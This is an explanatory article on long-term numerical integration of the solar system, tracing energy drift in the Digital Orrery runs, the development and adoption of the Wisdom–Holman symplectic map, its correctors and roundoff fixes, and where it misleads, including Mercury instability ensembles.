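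The 1986 runs covered 100 million years forward and 100 million years backward from the present. Applegate, Douglas and colleagues (1986) reported that Pluto's orbit stayed stable throughout but varied in slow cycles as long as 137 million years. A simulation shorter than one such cycle is weak evidence about what happens later. But much longer runs were pointless while Jupiter's longitude was already off by 50 degrees and the error was growing as the square of time.

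### Searching for a step without drift

Sussman and Wisdom tried many step sizes and plotted the energy error against time for each. Each plot was nearly a straight line, sloping upwards at some step sizes and downwards at others. William Kahan, a specialist in computer arithmetic, had suggested that some step sizes in between might give almost no slope. After a dozen trial runs of three million years each, and many shorter ones, they chose a step of 32.7 days.

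Shortening the step from about 40 days to 32.7 days reduced the energy drift about 600-fold, from 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ a year. If truncation error had dominated, the drift should have fallen only about tenfold. Sussman and Wisdom were using step sizes at which truncation and roundoff errors were similar in size, and in that range the drift depends on the step in a complicated way. With the earlier step, the energy changed by an average of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ per step, close to the last binary digit that the Orrery kept. At 32.7 days the average change was about a thousandth of that digit, so errors of opposite sign must have cancelled almost completely.

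Such a cancellation might not have lasted. In double-precision tests on a single planet with a 32-day step, Skordos saw the energy error change sign and the position error temporarily shrink, but the improvement disappeared once truncation error dominated. Tuning the total energy could also have improved only that number. Jupiter holds about 85% of the outer planets' orbital energy, so a large error in Neptune's orbit would hardly show in the total.

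Sussman and Wisdom therefore checked the positions directly by integrating the planets forward for three million years and then back to the start, using a range of step sizes. With a 32.7-day step, every planet returned to within about 1,500 km of its starting position, after Jupiter had travelled 2.5 × 10¹⁵ km. This is a good test for a Störmer method because its drift doesn't undo itself on the way back. The Verlet method would return to its starting point, apart from roundoff, even if the computed path was wrong, so this would be a poor test of its accuracy.

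The full run covered 845 million years and, according to Wisdom's *Long Term Evolution of the Solar System*, took about three months on the Orrery. The relative energy error still grew almost linearly, reaching 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the end, so the tuned step had slowed the drift but not stopped it. Sussman and Wisdom estimated Jupiter's longitude error at about 4 arcminutes after 100 million years and 5 degrees at the end of the run.

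They compared the result with the main earlier integrations of the outer planets. Cohen, Hubbard and Oesterwinter had covered one million years in 1973, and Kinoshita and Nakai had covered six million in 1984. The closest comparable integration was the Long-term Gravitational Study of the Outer Planets, or LONGSTOP. Its aim, according to *Project LONGSTOP*, was to study the planets' stability over 100 million years, and it covered 50 million years both forward and backward in time. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the longitude formula above to each drift rate, assuming that all the energy error is in Jupiter's orbit.

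| Integration | Years covered | Growth of relative energy error per year | Jupiter's longitude error after 100 million years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Hubbard and Oesterwinter, 1973 | 1 million | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 55° |
| Kinoshita and Nakai, 1984 | 6 million | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 110° |
| Digital Orrery, 1986 | 200 million | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 41° |
| LONGSTOP | 100 million | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 57° |
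| Digital Orrery, 1988 | 845 million | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.07° |

The longitude figures are rough. For the 1984 integration, Grazier and colleagues quote an error of 0.83 degrees over five million years, about three times what the formula gives. The table still shows why drift had mattered little in 1973. After only one million years, the first integration's drift would have moved Jupiter by about 20 arcseconds.

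### Roundoff and the chaos of Pluto

The long integration showed that Pluto's motion is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 20 million years. This means that the distance between two simulated Plutos with almost identical starting points grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 million years. Sussman and Wisdom measured this partly by following several such Plutos.

At first the Plutos separated as t^(3/2), as Brouwer's law predicts. Plutos orbiting the Sun with no other planets separated at the same rate, so the early separation came entirely from numerical error. The relative growth rate of t^(3/2) is 1.5/t, which stays above the chaotic rate of 1 per 20 million years for the first 30 million years.

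One of their measurements was wrong because they overlooked this. During the first half of the run, the program moved the simulated Plutos close together again every 275,000 years, a standard way of keeping them near enough to measure. Each time, roundoff dominated their separation before the effect of chaos could be seen, so the calculated rate of divergence was about four times too high. They discarded that estimate and used the second half of the run. They also solved separate equations for the growth of an infinitely small displacement, which avoid this problem, and got the same Lyapunov time.

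Chaos also means the run can't predict where Pluto will be, though it is good evidence about the kind of orbit Pluto has. They extrapolated from the forward-and-back test an error of less than 10 arcminutes in Pluto's longitude after 845 million years, but that test was too short for chaos to amplify the error. Over a few hundred million years, simulated Plutos that had started almost together ended up on opposite sides of the Sun.

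Sussman and Wisdom thought uncertainty in the planets' masses and starting positions limited their results more than the integrator did. They also treated Pluto as massless and left out general relativity and the inner planets.

### Averaging the orbits, or taking shorter steps

The inner planets were much harder to include. Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 days, so a Störmer method with as many steps per orbit as the Orrery used for Jupiter would need a step of about 16 hours. In 1991 Quinn, Tremaine and Duncan published the longest direct integration of the whole solar system until then, which covered three million years and included relativity.

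Jacques Laskar avoided the short steps by averaging the equations over the planets' orbital motion. The averaged equations describe how the orbits slowly change shape and tilt but omit each planet's position along its orbit, so no longitude error accumulates and the program can take far longer steps. Laskar derived the equations, which have more than 100,000 terms, using computer algebra. In 1989 he followed eight planets for 100 million years forward and backward in time and found that their orbits were chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of only five million years.

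The weakness of this approach is that its equations are approximate, because Laskar had to cut off the series at some power of the masses, eccentricities and inclinations. When he, Quinn and Tremaine compared the two calculations over three million years, the largest difference in eccentricity was 0.0081, for Saturn. Wisdom notes that it was unclear how much of this difference came from the cut-off and how much from differences in the physics each calculation included. Confirming the chaos required integrating the full equations over a much longer time.

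By 1991 energy drift was a familiar problem, and Kinoshita and Nakai called it the most serious one in long planetary integrations. Specialists could measure it in advance, and Sussman and Wisdom had reduced it enough to follow the outer planets for 845 million years without a symplectic integrator. But they had needed a purpose-built computer, a long search for the right step size and three months of running time. Kinoshita and Nakai's sixth-order symplectic integrator showed no energy drift on the outer planets, but it needed seven force evaluations per step and took about five times as long as Störmer's method.

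## How does the Wisdom–Holman map work, and why was it adopted?

In 1991 Jack Wisdom and Matthew Holman published an integrator that could follow the outer planets in steps of about a year, eleven times longer than the steps used on the Digital Orrery computer. It alternates between moving each planet along an exact Kepler orbit and making small changes to its velocity to account for the other planets' gravity. In exact arithmetic the method has no energy drift, but those who adopted it in the 1990s mostly praised its speed.

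### Adding fast terms instead of removing them

The idea grew out of averaging, which Laskar also used. If a quantity changes at a rate A cos(Ωt), it never moves more than A/Ω from its average, so terms that oscillate quickly have little lasting effect. Astronomers therefore often dropped them from the equations. After studying Boris Chirikov's work on chaos, Wisdom reasoned that if removing fast terms is harmless, adding other fast terms should be too, and one could choose them to make the equations easy to solve.

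Wisdom first used this approach in 1982 for asteroids whose orbital periods form a simple ratio with Jupiter's. He removed the fast terms from Jupiter's pull, then added new ones that turned the remaining resonant part into a sequence of instantaneous kicks. Between kicks he could solve the motion with a formula, so the program was very fast. But he explains that the formulas came from a truncated series and failed for very elongated or tilted orbits. Each new resonance also needed its own derivation.

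In *The dynamical systems approach to numerical integration* (2018), Wisdom recalls realizing soon afterwards that he could add fast terms without first removing any. In 1987 he tried this on the model of a star in a galaxy from the first section. He split its Hamiltonian once into kinetic and potential energy, as the Verlet method does, and once into a pair of springs and a small coupling between them. He showed the results in talks but didn't publish them.

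The 1991 method applies the second kind of split to the planets:

> H = H_Kepler + H_interaction

H_Kepler describes planets that feel only the central attraction, and H_interaction contains the much weaker pulls between planets. The program replaces the continuous interaction by a kick every h units of time, each strong enough to make up for the whole interval. Mathematically, this multiplies the interaction by a row of evenly spaced spikes, which is the same as multiplying it by

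> 1 + 2 cos(Ωt) + 2 cos(2Ωt) + 2 cos(3Ωt) + …, with Ω = 2π/h

The 1 stands for the true interaction. The other terms oscillate with period h or shorter, so by Wisdom's argument they should average out.

The Verlet method also uses kicks, but its kicks include the Sun's pull. The fast terms it adds are therefore about a thousand times stronger than those of the Wisdom–Holman map, whose kicks include only the pull between planets.

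### One step of the map

To advance the planets by a time h, the program does three things:

1. It moves every planet along its own Kepler orbit for a time h/2.
2. It holds the positions fixed and changes each velocity by h times the acceleration due to the interaction.
3. It moves every planet along its new Kepler orbit for another h/2.

The last half move of one step and the first half move of the next follow the same orbit, so the program can combine them. It then alternates whole Kepler moves with kicks, except at the start and end of a run. Both pieces of the motion are Hamiltonian, so the map is symplectic by the rule in the first section.

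The two halves of this scheme seem to call for different coordinates. Kepler motion is simple when described by the orbit's size, shape and orientation, as astronomers usually do. But the pull between two planets depends on the distance between them, which is simple only in ordinary x, y and z coordinates. The pull becomes the same kind of long series that had limited the 1982 method if it is written in terms of the orbits. Converting between the two sets of coordinates at every step would be exact but slow.

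Wisdom and Holman avoided this with a method due to Gauss. A planet on a Kepler orbit stays in one plane, and its starting position r₀ and velocity v₀ mark out that plane. Its later position and velocity must therefore be combinations of these two:

> r = f r₀ + g v₀, and v = ḟ r₀ + ġ v₀

where f, g and their rates of change ḟ and ġ are plain numbers. On a circular orbit with angular speed n, they are f = cos(nh) and g = sin(nh)/n. On an ellipse, the program first has to solve Kepler's equation, which relates the time to the distance travelled round the orbit and has no closed solution, so the program improves a guess until it is accurate enough. The whole calculation stays in x, y and z.

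The Sun's own motion is a further complication. Jupiter pulls the Sun round a circle slightly larger than the Sun, and this affects every other planet. Measuring all positions from the Sun adds terms to the kinetic energy that mix the planets' momenta, so the Kepler part no longer separates into independent orbits. Wisdom and Holman used Jacobi coordinates, which measure each planet's position from the centre of mass of everything inside its orbit. Jupiter's position is measured from the centre of mass of the Sun and the inner planets, Saturn's from the centre of mass of those bodies and Jupiter, and so on outwards. In these coordinates the kinetic energy is a sum of squares, with one term per planet and one for the system as a whole. The conversion needs only a few additions and multiplications per planet.

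### How large the error is

Write ε for the ratio of a typical planet's mass to the Sun's, about 0.001 for Jupiter. In relative terms, the energy errors scale as

> Verlet: h², Wisdom–Holman map: ε h²

*Fast and Furious* (Vavilov, Eggl and Greenstreet, 2026) derives the second formula from the map's shadow Hamiltonian, which differs from the true one by terms of this size. The error is zero with only one planet, because the map then follows the exact orbit.

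The difference is large in practice. For a planet on a circular orbit of given radius, the Verlet method has the same frequency error as for the spring in the first section. With a one-year step, it would move Jupiter about 1.2% too fast, putting it one orbit ahead after roughly a thousand years. Hernandez and Dehnen (2016) work out all the second-order error terms of both methods in *A study of symplectic integrators for planetary system problems* and call the ordinary leapfrog "uninteresting" for the solar system.

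By these scalings, the map could take steps about 32 times longer than Verlet's for the same energy error, since 32² is about 1,000. The gain is smaller if such a step would not be short compared with the shortest orbital period. Hernandez and Dehnen suggest a step of about 5% of that period. Wisdom and Holman used a one-year step, which was 8% of Jupiter's period.

Wisdom thinks the shadow Hamiltonian is the wrong way to explain why the map works. Alternating kicks and drifts for a simple pendulum produce chaotic motion from some starting points. If a shadow energy were exactly conserved, each trajectory would stay on a single curve and none could be chaotic, so the series that defines the shadow energy can't converge. He prefers to describe the map by its own Hamiltonian, which includes all the added fast terms and is exact. His objection applies only to claims of exact conservation, so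 it doesn't contradict the theorem in the first section, which guarantees near conservation for small steps.

### The runs that persuaded people

*Symplectic maps for the n-body problem* (Wisdom and Holman, 1991) tested the map by following the outer planets for a billion years and comparing the result with the Orrery's 845-million-year run. According to Wisdom, the agreement was astonishing. The map reproduced the 137-million-year cycle in Pluto's orbit and, in detail, even slower changes in its tilt. Pluto's motion was again chaotic, with a Lyapunov time consistent with the Orrery result.

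The agreement strongly supported both calculations because they had little in common. They used different integrators and ran on different computers with different numerical precision. The map also used an untuned step size, while Sussman and Wisdom had tuned the Orrery's.

The map took less than two weeks on an ordinary Hewlett-Packard workstation, compared with about three months for the earlier integration on the Orrery. Most of the saving probably came from the longer time step, which reduced the number of steps from 9.4 billion to about one billion. Each step took roughly a millisecond on either machine, although the comparison is inexact because the two programs did different work in each step.

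The next test was the whole solar system, where Laskar's averaged equations had given a Lyapunov time of only five million years. Wisdom later explained that this result needed checking because cutting off a series can create chaos where there is none. For example, the Toda lattice, a chain of particles joined by a special kind of spring, is perfectly regular, but keeping only the first few terms of its forces turns it into the chaotic star-in-a-galaxy model.

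Sussman and Wisdom ran the map on the Supercomputer Toolkit, a successor to the Orrery that was about twenty times faster. Their eight runs, each covering nearly 100 million years, took about 1,000 hours in total. They used the same starting positions and physics, including relativity and the effect of the Moon, as Quinn, Tremaine and Duncan's conventional three-million-year integration so they could compare the two directly. The table shows the largest differences in eccentricity between the two integrations over those three million years.

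| Planet | Laskar's averaged equations against the conventional integration | Wisdom–Holman map against the conventional integration |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.0041 | 0.000018 |
| Venus | 0.0020 | 0.000065 |
| Earth | 0.0024 | 0.000059 |
| Mars | 0.0041 | 0.000132 |
| Jupiter | 0.0038 | 0.000047 |
| Saturn | 0.0081 | 0.000162 |
| Uranus | 0.0051 | 0.000008 |
| Neptune | 0.0026 | 0.000002 |
| Pluto | not included | 0.000001 |

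The map agreed with the conventional integration at least thirty times better than the averaged equations did, although its time step was about ten times longer than the conventional one. The direction of Mercury's closest approach to the Sun differed by only about 0.0001 radians between the map and the conventional integration, over a period in which relativity alone turns that direction through a full circle.

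The evidence for chaos was less clear. Until near the end of the runs, regular variations dominated the usual measure of how fast solar systems with nearly identical starting conditions separate. Sussman and Wisdom therefore left out the planets' positions along their orbits and measured only the separation in the orbits' shapes and tilts. This grew exponentially, first with a time scale of about 20 million years and later with one of about 5 million. The result deserves some suspicion because they devised this measure after the usual one had failed, but the 5-million-year figure matched Laskar's, which he had obtained with completely different equations.

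The speed also made large surveys possible. Holman and Wisdom placed several thousand massless particles among the outer planets and followed them for 20 million years. Most orbits between the planets were unstable.

### Speed or freedom from drift?

Hiroshi Kinoshita, Haruo Yoshida and Hiroshi Nakai in Japan independently published the same kind of integrator in 1991. They seem to have started from a different problem, how to prevent energy drift.

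For Wisdom, being symplectic "was never the motivating property". The 1982 map was symplectic too, but he says nobody realized this until after he published it. In his 1992 account, he introduces the new map as typically ten times faster than the methods then in use.

Astronomers adopted the Wisdom–Holman map because it both removed the drift and saved computing time. Kinoshita and Nakai's sixth-order symplectic integrator also removed the drift, but it was slower than Störmer's method.

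Kinoshita and Nakai's own group also gave speed as a reason. In *Numerical experiments to inspect the long-term stability of the planetary motion*, Ito, Kinoshita and colleagues (1996) chose the map because it suited nearly Keplerian motion and was "an order of magnitude faster". They followed all nine planets for about 250 million years into the past and the future with a ten-day step. The computation took about six months, and the relative energy error was around one part in ten billion. They estimated that after five billion years the Earth's computed position would be off by about twenty orbits. They accepted this error because they were studying how much the orbits changed shape, not where the planets were.

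Later authors also emphasize speed. *Non-Keplerian Dynamics* (2010), a review of methods for planets around other stars, says the speed of symplectic integrators allowed some of the first long simulations of all the planets. *Mercury-Arχes* (2026), which describes a new program for studying planet formation, gives both reasons: symplectic integrators are about ten times faster, and their energy errors don't build up.

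The two reasons aren't completely separate. The map can take long steps partly because its errors stay bounded. If errors had accumulated with each one-year step, a billion-year run would have needed much shorter steps. The lack of drift therefore seems to have been necessary for the map's success, while its speed persuaded people to switch.

### From one program to many

Wisdom and Holman's original program is not public, so the method spread through other people's versions. Harold Levison and Martin Duncan wrote the SWIFT package in the 1990s, and SWIFTER later succeeded it. John Chambers developed MERCURY, which switches to a conventional integrator when two planets come close together. Hanno Rein and Shang-Fei Liu released REBOUND in 2012.

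Many of these programs replaced Jacobi coordinates, which depend on the order of the planets and are awkward to use if orbits cross or planets collide and merge. In 1998 Duncan, Levison and Man Hoi Lee introduced "democratic heliocentric" coordinates, which measure every planet's position from the Sun and its momentum relative to the centre of mass. A program can then add or remove planets in any order. Wisdom and Holman had considered coordinates of this type in 1991 but wrongly dismissed them, as Wisdom soon admitted. According to Hernandez and Dehnen, the disadvantage is that the map is no longer exact even when a single planet orbits the Sun.

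### Reading the right variables

The fast terms that the map adds make the computed energy oscillate, even if they have no lasting effect. Wisdom and William Tittemore ran into this problem in the 1980s while studying the moons of Uranus. They realized that the map's positions and velocities differed slightly from the real ones and worked out how to convert between the two. In 1996 Wisdom, Holman and Jihad Touma published a general version of this conversion, called a symplectic corrector.

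The spring from the first section shows how the corrector works. With a step of 0.1, velocity Verlet conserves p² + 0.9975q² instead of p² + q². Before the run, the program multiplies the displacement by 1.0006 and divides the momentum by the same number. It reverses this scaling whenever it prints a result. The printed points then lie on an exact circle, and the wobble disappears. The spring still oscillates 0.04% too fast, because the corrector leaves the integration steps unchanged.

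For planets the conversion is more complicated, and the program carries it out by a short sequence of Kepler moves and kicks, some of them backwards in time. It takes almost no computing time, since the program needs it only at the start and when it prints results. The remaining error is

> ε hᴷ + ε² h²

where K is the order of the corrector. For small steps the second term dominates, and it is smaller than the original error by a factor of ε. With planets as heavy as Jupiter, that means about a thousand.

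Wisdom and his co-authors applied a corrector to the stored results of the 1992 runs, which reduced the apparent error about a thousandfold without any new integration. Most of that error had come from treating the map's variables as the real positions and velocities.

Jacques Laskar and Philippe Robutel took a different approach in 2001, dividing each step into several Kepler moves and kicks whose lengths are chosen so that more of the error terms cancel. They reported improving on the original map by several orders of magnitude with the same amount of computation, and Laskar used one of these integrators, SABA4, in later long integrations. They doubted that Wisdom's corrector made sense for chaotic motion.

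In 2018 Wisdom compared the methods in several thousand runs of the outer planets, each lasting 5.5 million years. A SABA4 step took about 4.3 times as long as a step of the map with a corrector, and the corrected map was always more accurate for the same computing time. He also tested a version from the 1996 paper that slightly alters the kicks to remove the ε²h² term. It took 1.6 times as long per step as the original map and outperformed the best of Laskar and Robutel's methods in the test.

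These results don't directly contradict Laskar and Robutel, who had compared their methods with the map without a corrector. Wisdom was also comparing his own method with a rival's, using programs he had written, and he measured only the energy error. Rein, Tamayo and Brown (2019), in *High order symplectic integrators for planetary dynamics and their implementation in REBOUND*, made both families available in one program, so users can run their own comparisons.

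Hernandez and Dehnen question whether high-order integrators are useful for long runs. They see little point in computing positions more precisely, because chaos makes it impossible to draw conclusions from exact positions after a long enough time. Extra accuracy had mattered little in simulations of liquids for the same reason.

### The drift that remained

The programs astronomers used still had an energy drift. Rein and Tamayo (2015), in *WHFast*, simulated the four giant planets with several public versions of the map, using a step of 1.5 days. The energy error eventually grew in proportion to time in MERCURY, SWIFTER and REBOUND's older version of the map.

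The drift came from biased rounding in the programs, not from the mathematics of the map. The roundoff errors tended to have the same sign. In SWIFTER's version, the drift overtook the normal oscillation of the energy after about 10,000 orbits of Jupiter. The size of that oscillation implies a drift of very roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year, about as large as in the Störmer integrations of the mid-1980s. The drift would normally have been much smaller, because such errors build up with the number of steps, and people usually take steps far longer than the 1.5 days used here. Still, astronomers had used these programs for many years without removing the drift, which also suggests that it was not their main concern.

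Rein and Tamayo traced most of the bias to the solution of Kepler's equation and the conversion to and from Jacobi coordinates. Older programs solved Kepler's equation by improving a guess until the change fell below a fixed tolerance, which left a small error, often of the same sign. WHFast continues until the guess stops changing or alternates between two neighbouring values. In the coordinate conversion, algebraically identical formulas can differ in rounding error by orders of magnitude, and finding an unbiased one was harder than Rein and Tamayo had expected.

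They also changed how the program applies Gauss's functions. For a short step, f is close to 1, so multiplying the old position by f loses digits. WHFast instead calculates f − 1, uses it to find the small change in position, and then adds that change to the old position. Lippert and colleagues had corrected the velocities in molecular dynamics programs in much the same way.

With these changes, the energy error in WHFast grew only as the square root of time, in line with Brouwer's law. Rein and Tamayo believed it was the first public version of the map to achieve this. It was also 1.5 to 5 times faster than the others, partly because it converts between coordinates less often. Wisdom and Hernandez published an unbiased solver for Kepler's equation in the same year. Wisdom later found the same slow error growth in billion-year runs.

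The tests also showed that shortening the step can make results worse. Over 1,000 orbits of Jupiter, the older programs were most accurate with a step of about four days. With shorter steps, their errors rose steeply because the extra steps added more roundoff error than the truncation error they removed. This matters for simulating the full solar system because Mercury's 88-day orbit requires steps of about four days or less.

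### The map today

The fastest version uses a feature of recent processors that performs the same operation on eight numbers at once, which suits a system with eight planets. Javaheri, Rein and Tamayo (2023), in *WHFast512*, report that it runs up to 4.7 times faster than WHFast and follows all eight planets for five billion years in less than 1.4 days. In 1996 Ito and colleagues expected a calculation of that length to take several years. REBOUND's *WHFAST512* page reports major changes in July 2026, and the current version supports Jacobi coordinates, symplectic correctors and corrections for relativity.

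*A Coordinate System for Dynamical Instabilities in Hierarchical Systems in REBOUND* (2026) calls integrators of this type the "gold standard" for the long-term evolution of planetary systems. It also reports that when planets orbit one star of a widely separated pair, the map works surprisingly well in Jacobi coordinates but poorly in democratic heliocentric ones. Such systems should be difficult for the map because no single mass dominates. In solar-system tests that Vavilov and colleagues published in September 2026, WHFast was the fastest of the three integrators compared, but not the most accurate.

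Researchers now use the map on systems very different from the one it was built for. *Orbital stability of compact three-planet systems III. The role of three-body resonances* (2026) follows closely packed planets until their orbits cross or the innermost planet has completed ten billion orbits. It uses both MERCURY and WHFast with a step of 18 days. That is about twenty steps per orbit of the innermost planet, so a single run can take 200 billion steps.

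Geologists need to know the Earth's past orbit because changes in it affected the climate and left traces in sediments. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (2025) calculates that orbit for the past 56 million years with the map in Jacobi coordinates. Comparison with the geological record suggests that the standard solution is reliable back to about 58 million years ago. A calculation that uses newer starting positions diverges from that solution about 66 million years ago, and no integrator can remove the uncertainty that comes from the starting positions.

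## Where has the Wisdom–Holman map misled people while energy looked fine?

The Wisdom–Holman map can get orbits wrong even when the total energy stays steady. It can rotate a planet's ellipse at the wrong rate, or make Mercury look less stable than it is, while hardly changing the energy. Very elongated orbits and close encounters cause errors that do show up in the energy, though sometimes only after many orbits.

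### When the step resonates with the orbit

Wisdom justified the map by arguing that the fast terms it adds average out. That works for a nearly circular orbit, whose motion is close to a single slow oscillation. But a body on a very elongated orbit spends most of its time far from the Sun and then rushes past it. The sum of oscillations that describes this motion includes many strong ones at multiples of the orbital frequency, and some are as fast as the terms the map adds.

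In a step-size resonance, an orbit takes exactly k steps, so the kicks come at the same k places on every revolution and their effects can build up instead of cancelling. A single resonance does little harm, because the orbit usually just oscillates about the resonant period. But resonances can be so wide that they overlap, and an orbit with k steps per revolution can then wander into the region where k + 1 steps fit. According to a rule from Chirikov, whose work had inspired the map, this overlap produces chaos.

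Rauch and Holman (1998), in *Dynamical Chaos in the Wisdom-Holman Integrator*, tested the map on a body orbiting a fixed mass under an additional weak, constant force. The exact motion is regular, so any chaos has to come from the integrator. The constant force slowly stretches the orbit until it is almost a straight line through the centre. In a run with an initial eccentricity of 0.9 and 1,000 steps per orbit, the energy error stayed bounded at first. Once the orbit became too elongated for the steps to resolve the passage near the centre, the error began to wander at random, and the body eventually escaped to infinity. This was surprising because the map is exact for pure Kepler motion and the extra force matters least near the centre.

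When the force was a hundred times weaker and aligned with the orbit's long axis, the energy error stayed bounded, in some runs for about a billion orbits. The step had locked into resonance with the orbit, which made the errors cancel. Weakening the force further at the same step could break this lock and bring back the chaos. Rauch and Holman found no such islands of stability in more general problems, so users of the original map can't rely on them and need steps short enough to resolve the closest approach.

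In 2015 Wisdom proposed a practical rule for how short. If a planet with orbital period T and eccentricity e kept up the angular speed it has at its closest approach, it would complete an orbit in the time

> τ = T √((1 − e)³/(1 + e))

and the step should be no longer than about τ/16. That means about 25 steps per orbit for Mercury today, with an eccentricity of about 0.2, but about 700 at an eccentricity of 0.9 and more than 22,000 at 0.99.

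A repair by Seppo Mikkola needs less computation. It takes equal steps in an artificial time that runs at a rate of 1/r, where r is the distance from the central mass, so the steps are short in real time when the body is close to the centre and long when it is far away. The method stays symplectic because the program treats real time as one more coordinate. In the constant-force problem it kept the energy error bounded with 100 steps per orbit, and the motion stayed regular even with fewer than ten steps. It was also about 25% faster than the original map in some tests, because it doesn't have to solve Kepler's equation. However, it can't handle close encounters with other bodies.

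Rauch and Holman thought nearly all earlier studies had used short enough steps. They were less sure about simulations of meteorites and comets, which can hit the Sun when their orbits become very elongated. Simulations of planets on rounder orbits may also need carefully chosen steps if the planets' periods form a simple ratio. Jonkers (2025), in *Planetary Simulations Using the Wisdom–Holman Integrator*, found such systems strongly sensitive to step-size resonances, though this bachelor's thesis tested only a few systems.

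### Accurate energy, inaccurate precession

Over millions of years, the planets' orbits change mainly through slow effects such as precession, the turning of each ellipse. Mercury's orbit turns at about 5.6 arcseconds a year and Jupiter's at about 4.3. If the two rates become equal, Jupiter can stretch Mercury's orbit enough to endanger the planet. A simulation of the solar system's stability therefore needs accurate precession rates.

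Rein, Brown and Tamayo (2019), in *On the accuracy of symplectic integrators for secularly evolving planetary systems*, measured these rates in simulations of the eight planets over 20 million years, with time steps from 0.05 to 100 days. They used a run with IAS15, a very accurate conventional integrator, as the true answer. At short steps, all the integrators agreed on the rates to within about a billionth of an arcsecond a year, which supports using IAS15 as the reference.

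| Integrator | Longest step at which energy error is only roundoff | Precession of the inner planets |
|---|---|---|
| Original map | about 1 day | baseline |
| Map with symplectic corrector | about 8 days | no better |
| Map with corrector and altered kicks | about 8 days | much better |
| Laskar and Robutel's method with a correction step | about 20 days | much better |

The corrector reduced the energy error about a thousandfold at intermediate steps, but Mercury's precession rate was slightly less accurate. The corrector and the altered kicks looked equally good when judged by energy alone.

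One reason is that a few planets hold most of the energy, and Mercury has only about 0.2% of it. An error of one part in a million in the size of Mercury's orbit changes the total energy by two parts in a billion. Also, the energy of a Kepler orbit depends on its size but not on its shape or orientation, so an error in the direction of Mercury's ellipse would not change the energy.

The corrector fails because it removes the map's error term of size εh² but leaves the one of size ε²h², where ε is again the ratio of a planet's mass to the Sun's and h is the step. The remaining term is smaller, but it always turns the ellipse slightly in the same direction, so its effect grows with time. The removed term turns the ellipse back and forth, and its effects nearly cancel over each orbit.

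Rein and colleagues confirmed this with a model of just the Sun, Mercury and Saturn. They calculated the effect of each error term over a few dozen orbits and predicted that the smaller one would dominate after about 25,000 years. In a longer run, the corrector helped at first, but after about 100,000 years the direction of Mercury's ellipse was as inaccurate with it as without it.

Altering the kicks also removes the smaller term, as does the correction step in Laskar and Robutel's method. With such a method and a ten-day step, which gives fewer than nine steps per orbit, Mercury's precession rate was accurate to a billionth of an arcsecond a year. The corrector did improve the rates of the outer planets, by about a factor of ten for Jupiter and Saturn. The smaller term may build up less for these planets because they complete fewer orbits in 20 million years.

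The study also shows that the energy error can stop improving too early to be a useful guide to accuracy. For the original map, shortening the step below a day did not reduce the energy error further, because only roundoff was left, but the precession rates kept improving.

The study is evidence that energy is a poor way to rank integrators, but it doesn't overturn earlier conclusions about the solar system. The true rates change slowly over time, so for the inner planets they have a clear physical meaning only to about 1%.

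### Mercury's chances

If Mercury's orbit becomes elongated enough, the planet can collide with Venus or fall into the Sun. The planets' orbits are chaotic, so no single forecast is reliable. Researchers therefore run thousands of simulations from almost identical starting positions and count how many end in either outcome. Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published the first ensemble of thousands of such runs in 2009, which produced the widely quoted estimate that Mercury's orbit has about a 1% chance of becoming unstable in the next five billion years.

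In *Stepsize errors in the N-body problem*, Hernandez, Zeebe and Hadden (2021) argued that numerical chaos had affected all the ensembles they examined, because the steps were too long to resolve Mercury's closest approach to the Sun. Wisdom's rule limits the step to 3.6 days for Mercury's present orbit. The limit falls to 2.2 days at an eccentricity of 0.4, 1.3 days at 0.55, and 0.23 days at 0.85, where Mercury begins to encounter Venus. The table compares the steps in the main ensembles, including two that came later.

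| Ensemble | Runs | Step on Mercury's present orbit | Step as the orbit becomes elongated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laskar and Gastineau, 2009 | 2,501 | 9.13 days | shorter above eccentricity 0.4, length not stated |
| Zeebe, 2015 | 1,600 | 4 days | 1 day from about 0.55, a quarter of a day from 0.70 |
| Abbot and others, 2021 | 1,008 | 8.06 days | unchanged |
| Abbot and colleagues, fixed step | 2,750 | 3.16 days | unchanged |
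| Abbot and colleagues, variable step | 2,750 | within Wisdom's rule | halved whenever the rule requires it |

Laskar and Gastineau's step is effectively shorter than its nominal length, because their integrator divides it into several Kepler moves, the longest of which covers 0.577 of the step, or about 5.3 days. The 2021 ensemble therefore resolved Mercury's closest approach to the Sun worst, and it also had the most instabilities. Zeebe's ensemble had the shortest steps and the fewest instabilities. Hernandez and colleagues took this ordering as support for their argument, although Laskar and Gastineau's probabilities agreed with Zeebe's within the error bars.

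Hernandez and colleagues also compared Mercury's eccentricities in the 2021 ensemble and Zeebe's. The eccentricities were more spread out in the runs with the longer step, as expected if the longer step added numerical chaos. But they differed mainly before 3.5 billion years, while the instability probabilities differed mainly after it, which was puzzling. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledged that larger ensembles would strengthen the comparison. Switching to a higher-order integrator would not easily solve the problem, because several of them broke down at about the same step size as the original map.

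Hernandez then joined Dorian Abbot's group to run the larger ensembles. In *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022), Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues used the Wisdom–Holman map without correctors. They found no statistically significant differences among four ensembles at any time in the five billion years: their own fixed-step and variable-step ensembles, Laskar and Gastineau's, and Zeebe's. The group's 2021 ensemble differed significantly from three of these four at some point between 3.75 and 4.75 billion years. The results therefore supported both the criticism of the eight-day step and the 1% estimate for Mercury's instability.

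The four consistent ensembles contain 9,601 runs. Between 1.3 and 5 billion years from now, the probability P that Mercury has become unstable by a time t, in billions of years, follows

> log₁₀ P = −4.41 + 0.469 t

This gives about 0.1% after three billion years and 0.9% after five. The earliest instability in any run came after 1.3 billion years.

Wisdom's rule is much stricter than necessary for estimating these odds. At the eccentricity where Mercury's orbit reaches Venus's, it gives a step less than a tenth as long as the 3.16 days that worked. Abbot and colleagues suggest that the longer step worked because most runs in which Mercury's eccentricity stays above 0.4 for long become unstable anyway. Errors after that point hardly change the number of unstable runs. At 0.4, the rule gives a step of 2.2 days, not far below the one they used.

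Agreement between ensembles is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of runs. If each run has a 1% chance of instability, 2,750 runs produce only about 27 instabilities, and the count could easily be five higher or lower. The instability rates of two ensembles of that size would have to differ by about half a percentage point, which is half the rate, before the difference became statistically significant, so a smaller effect of the time step could have gone unnoticed.

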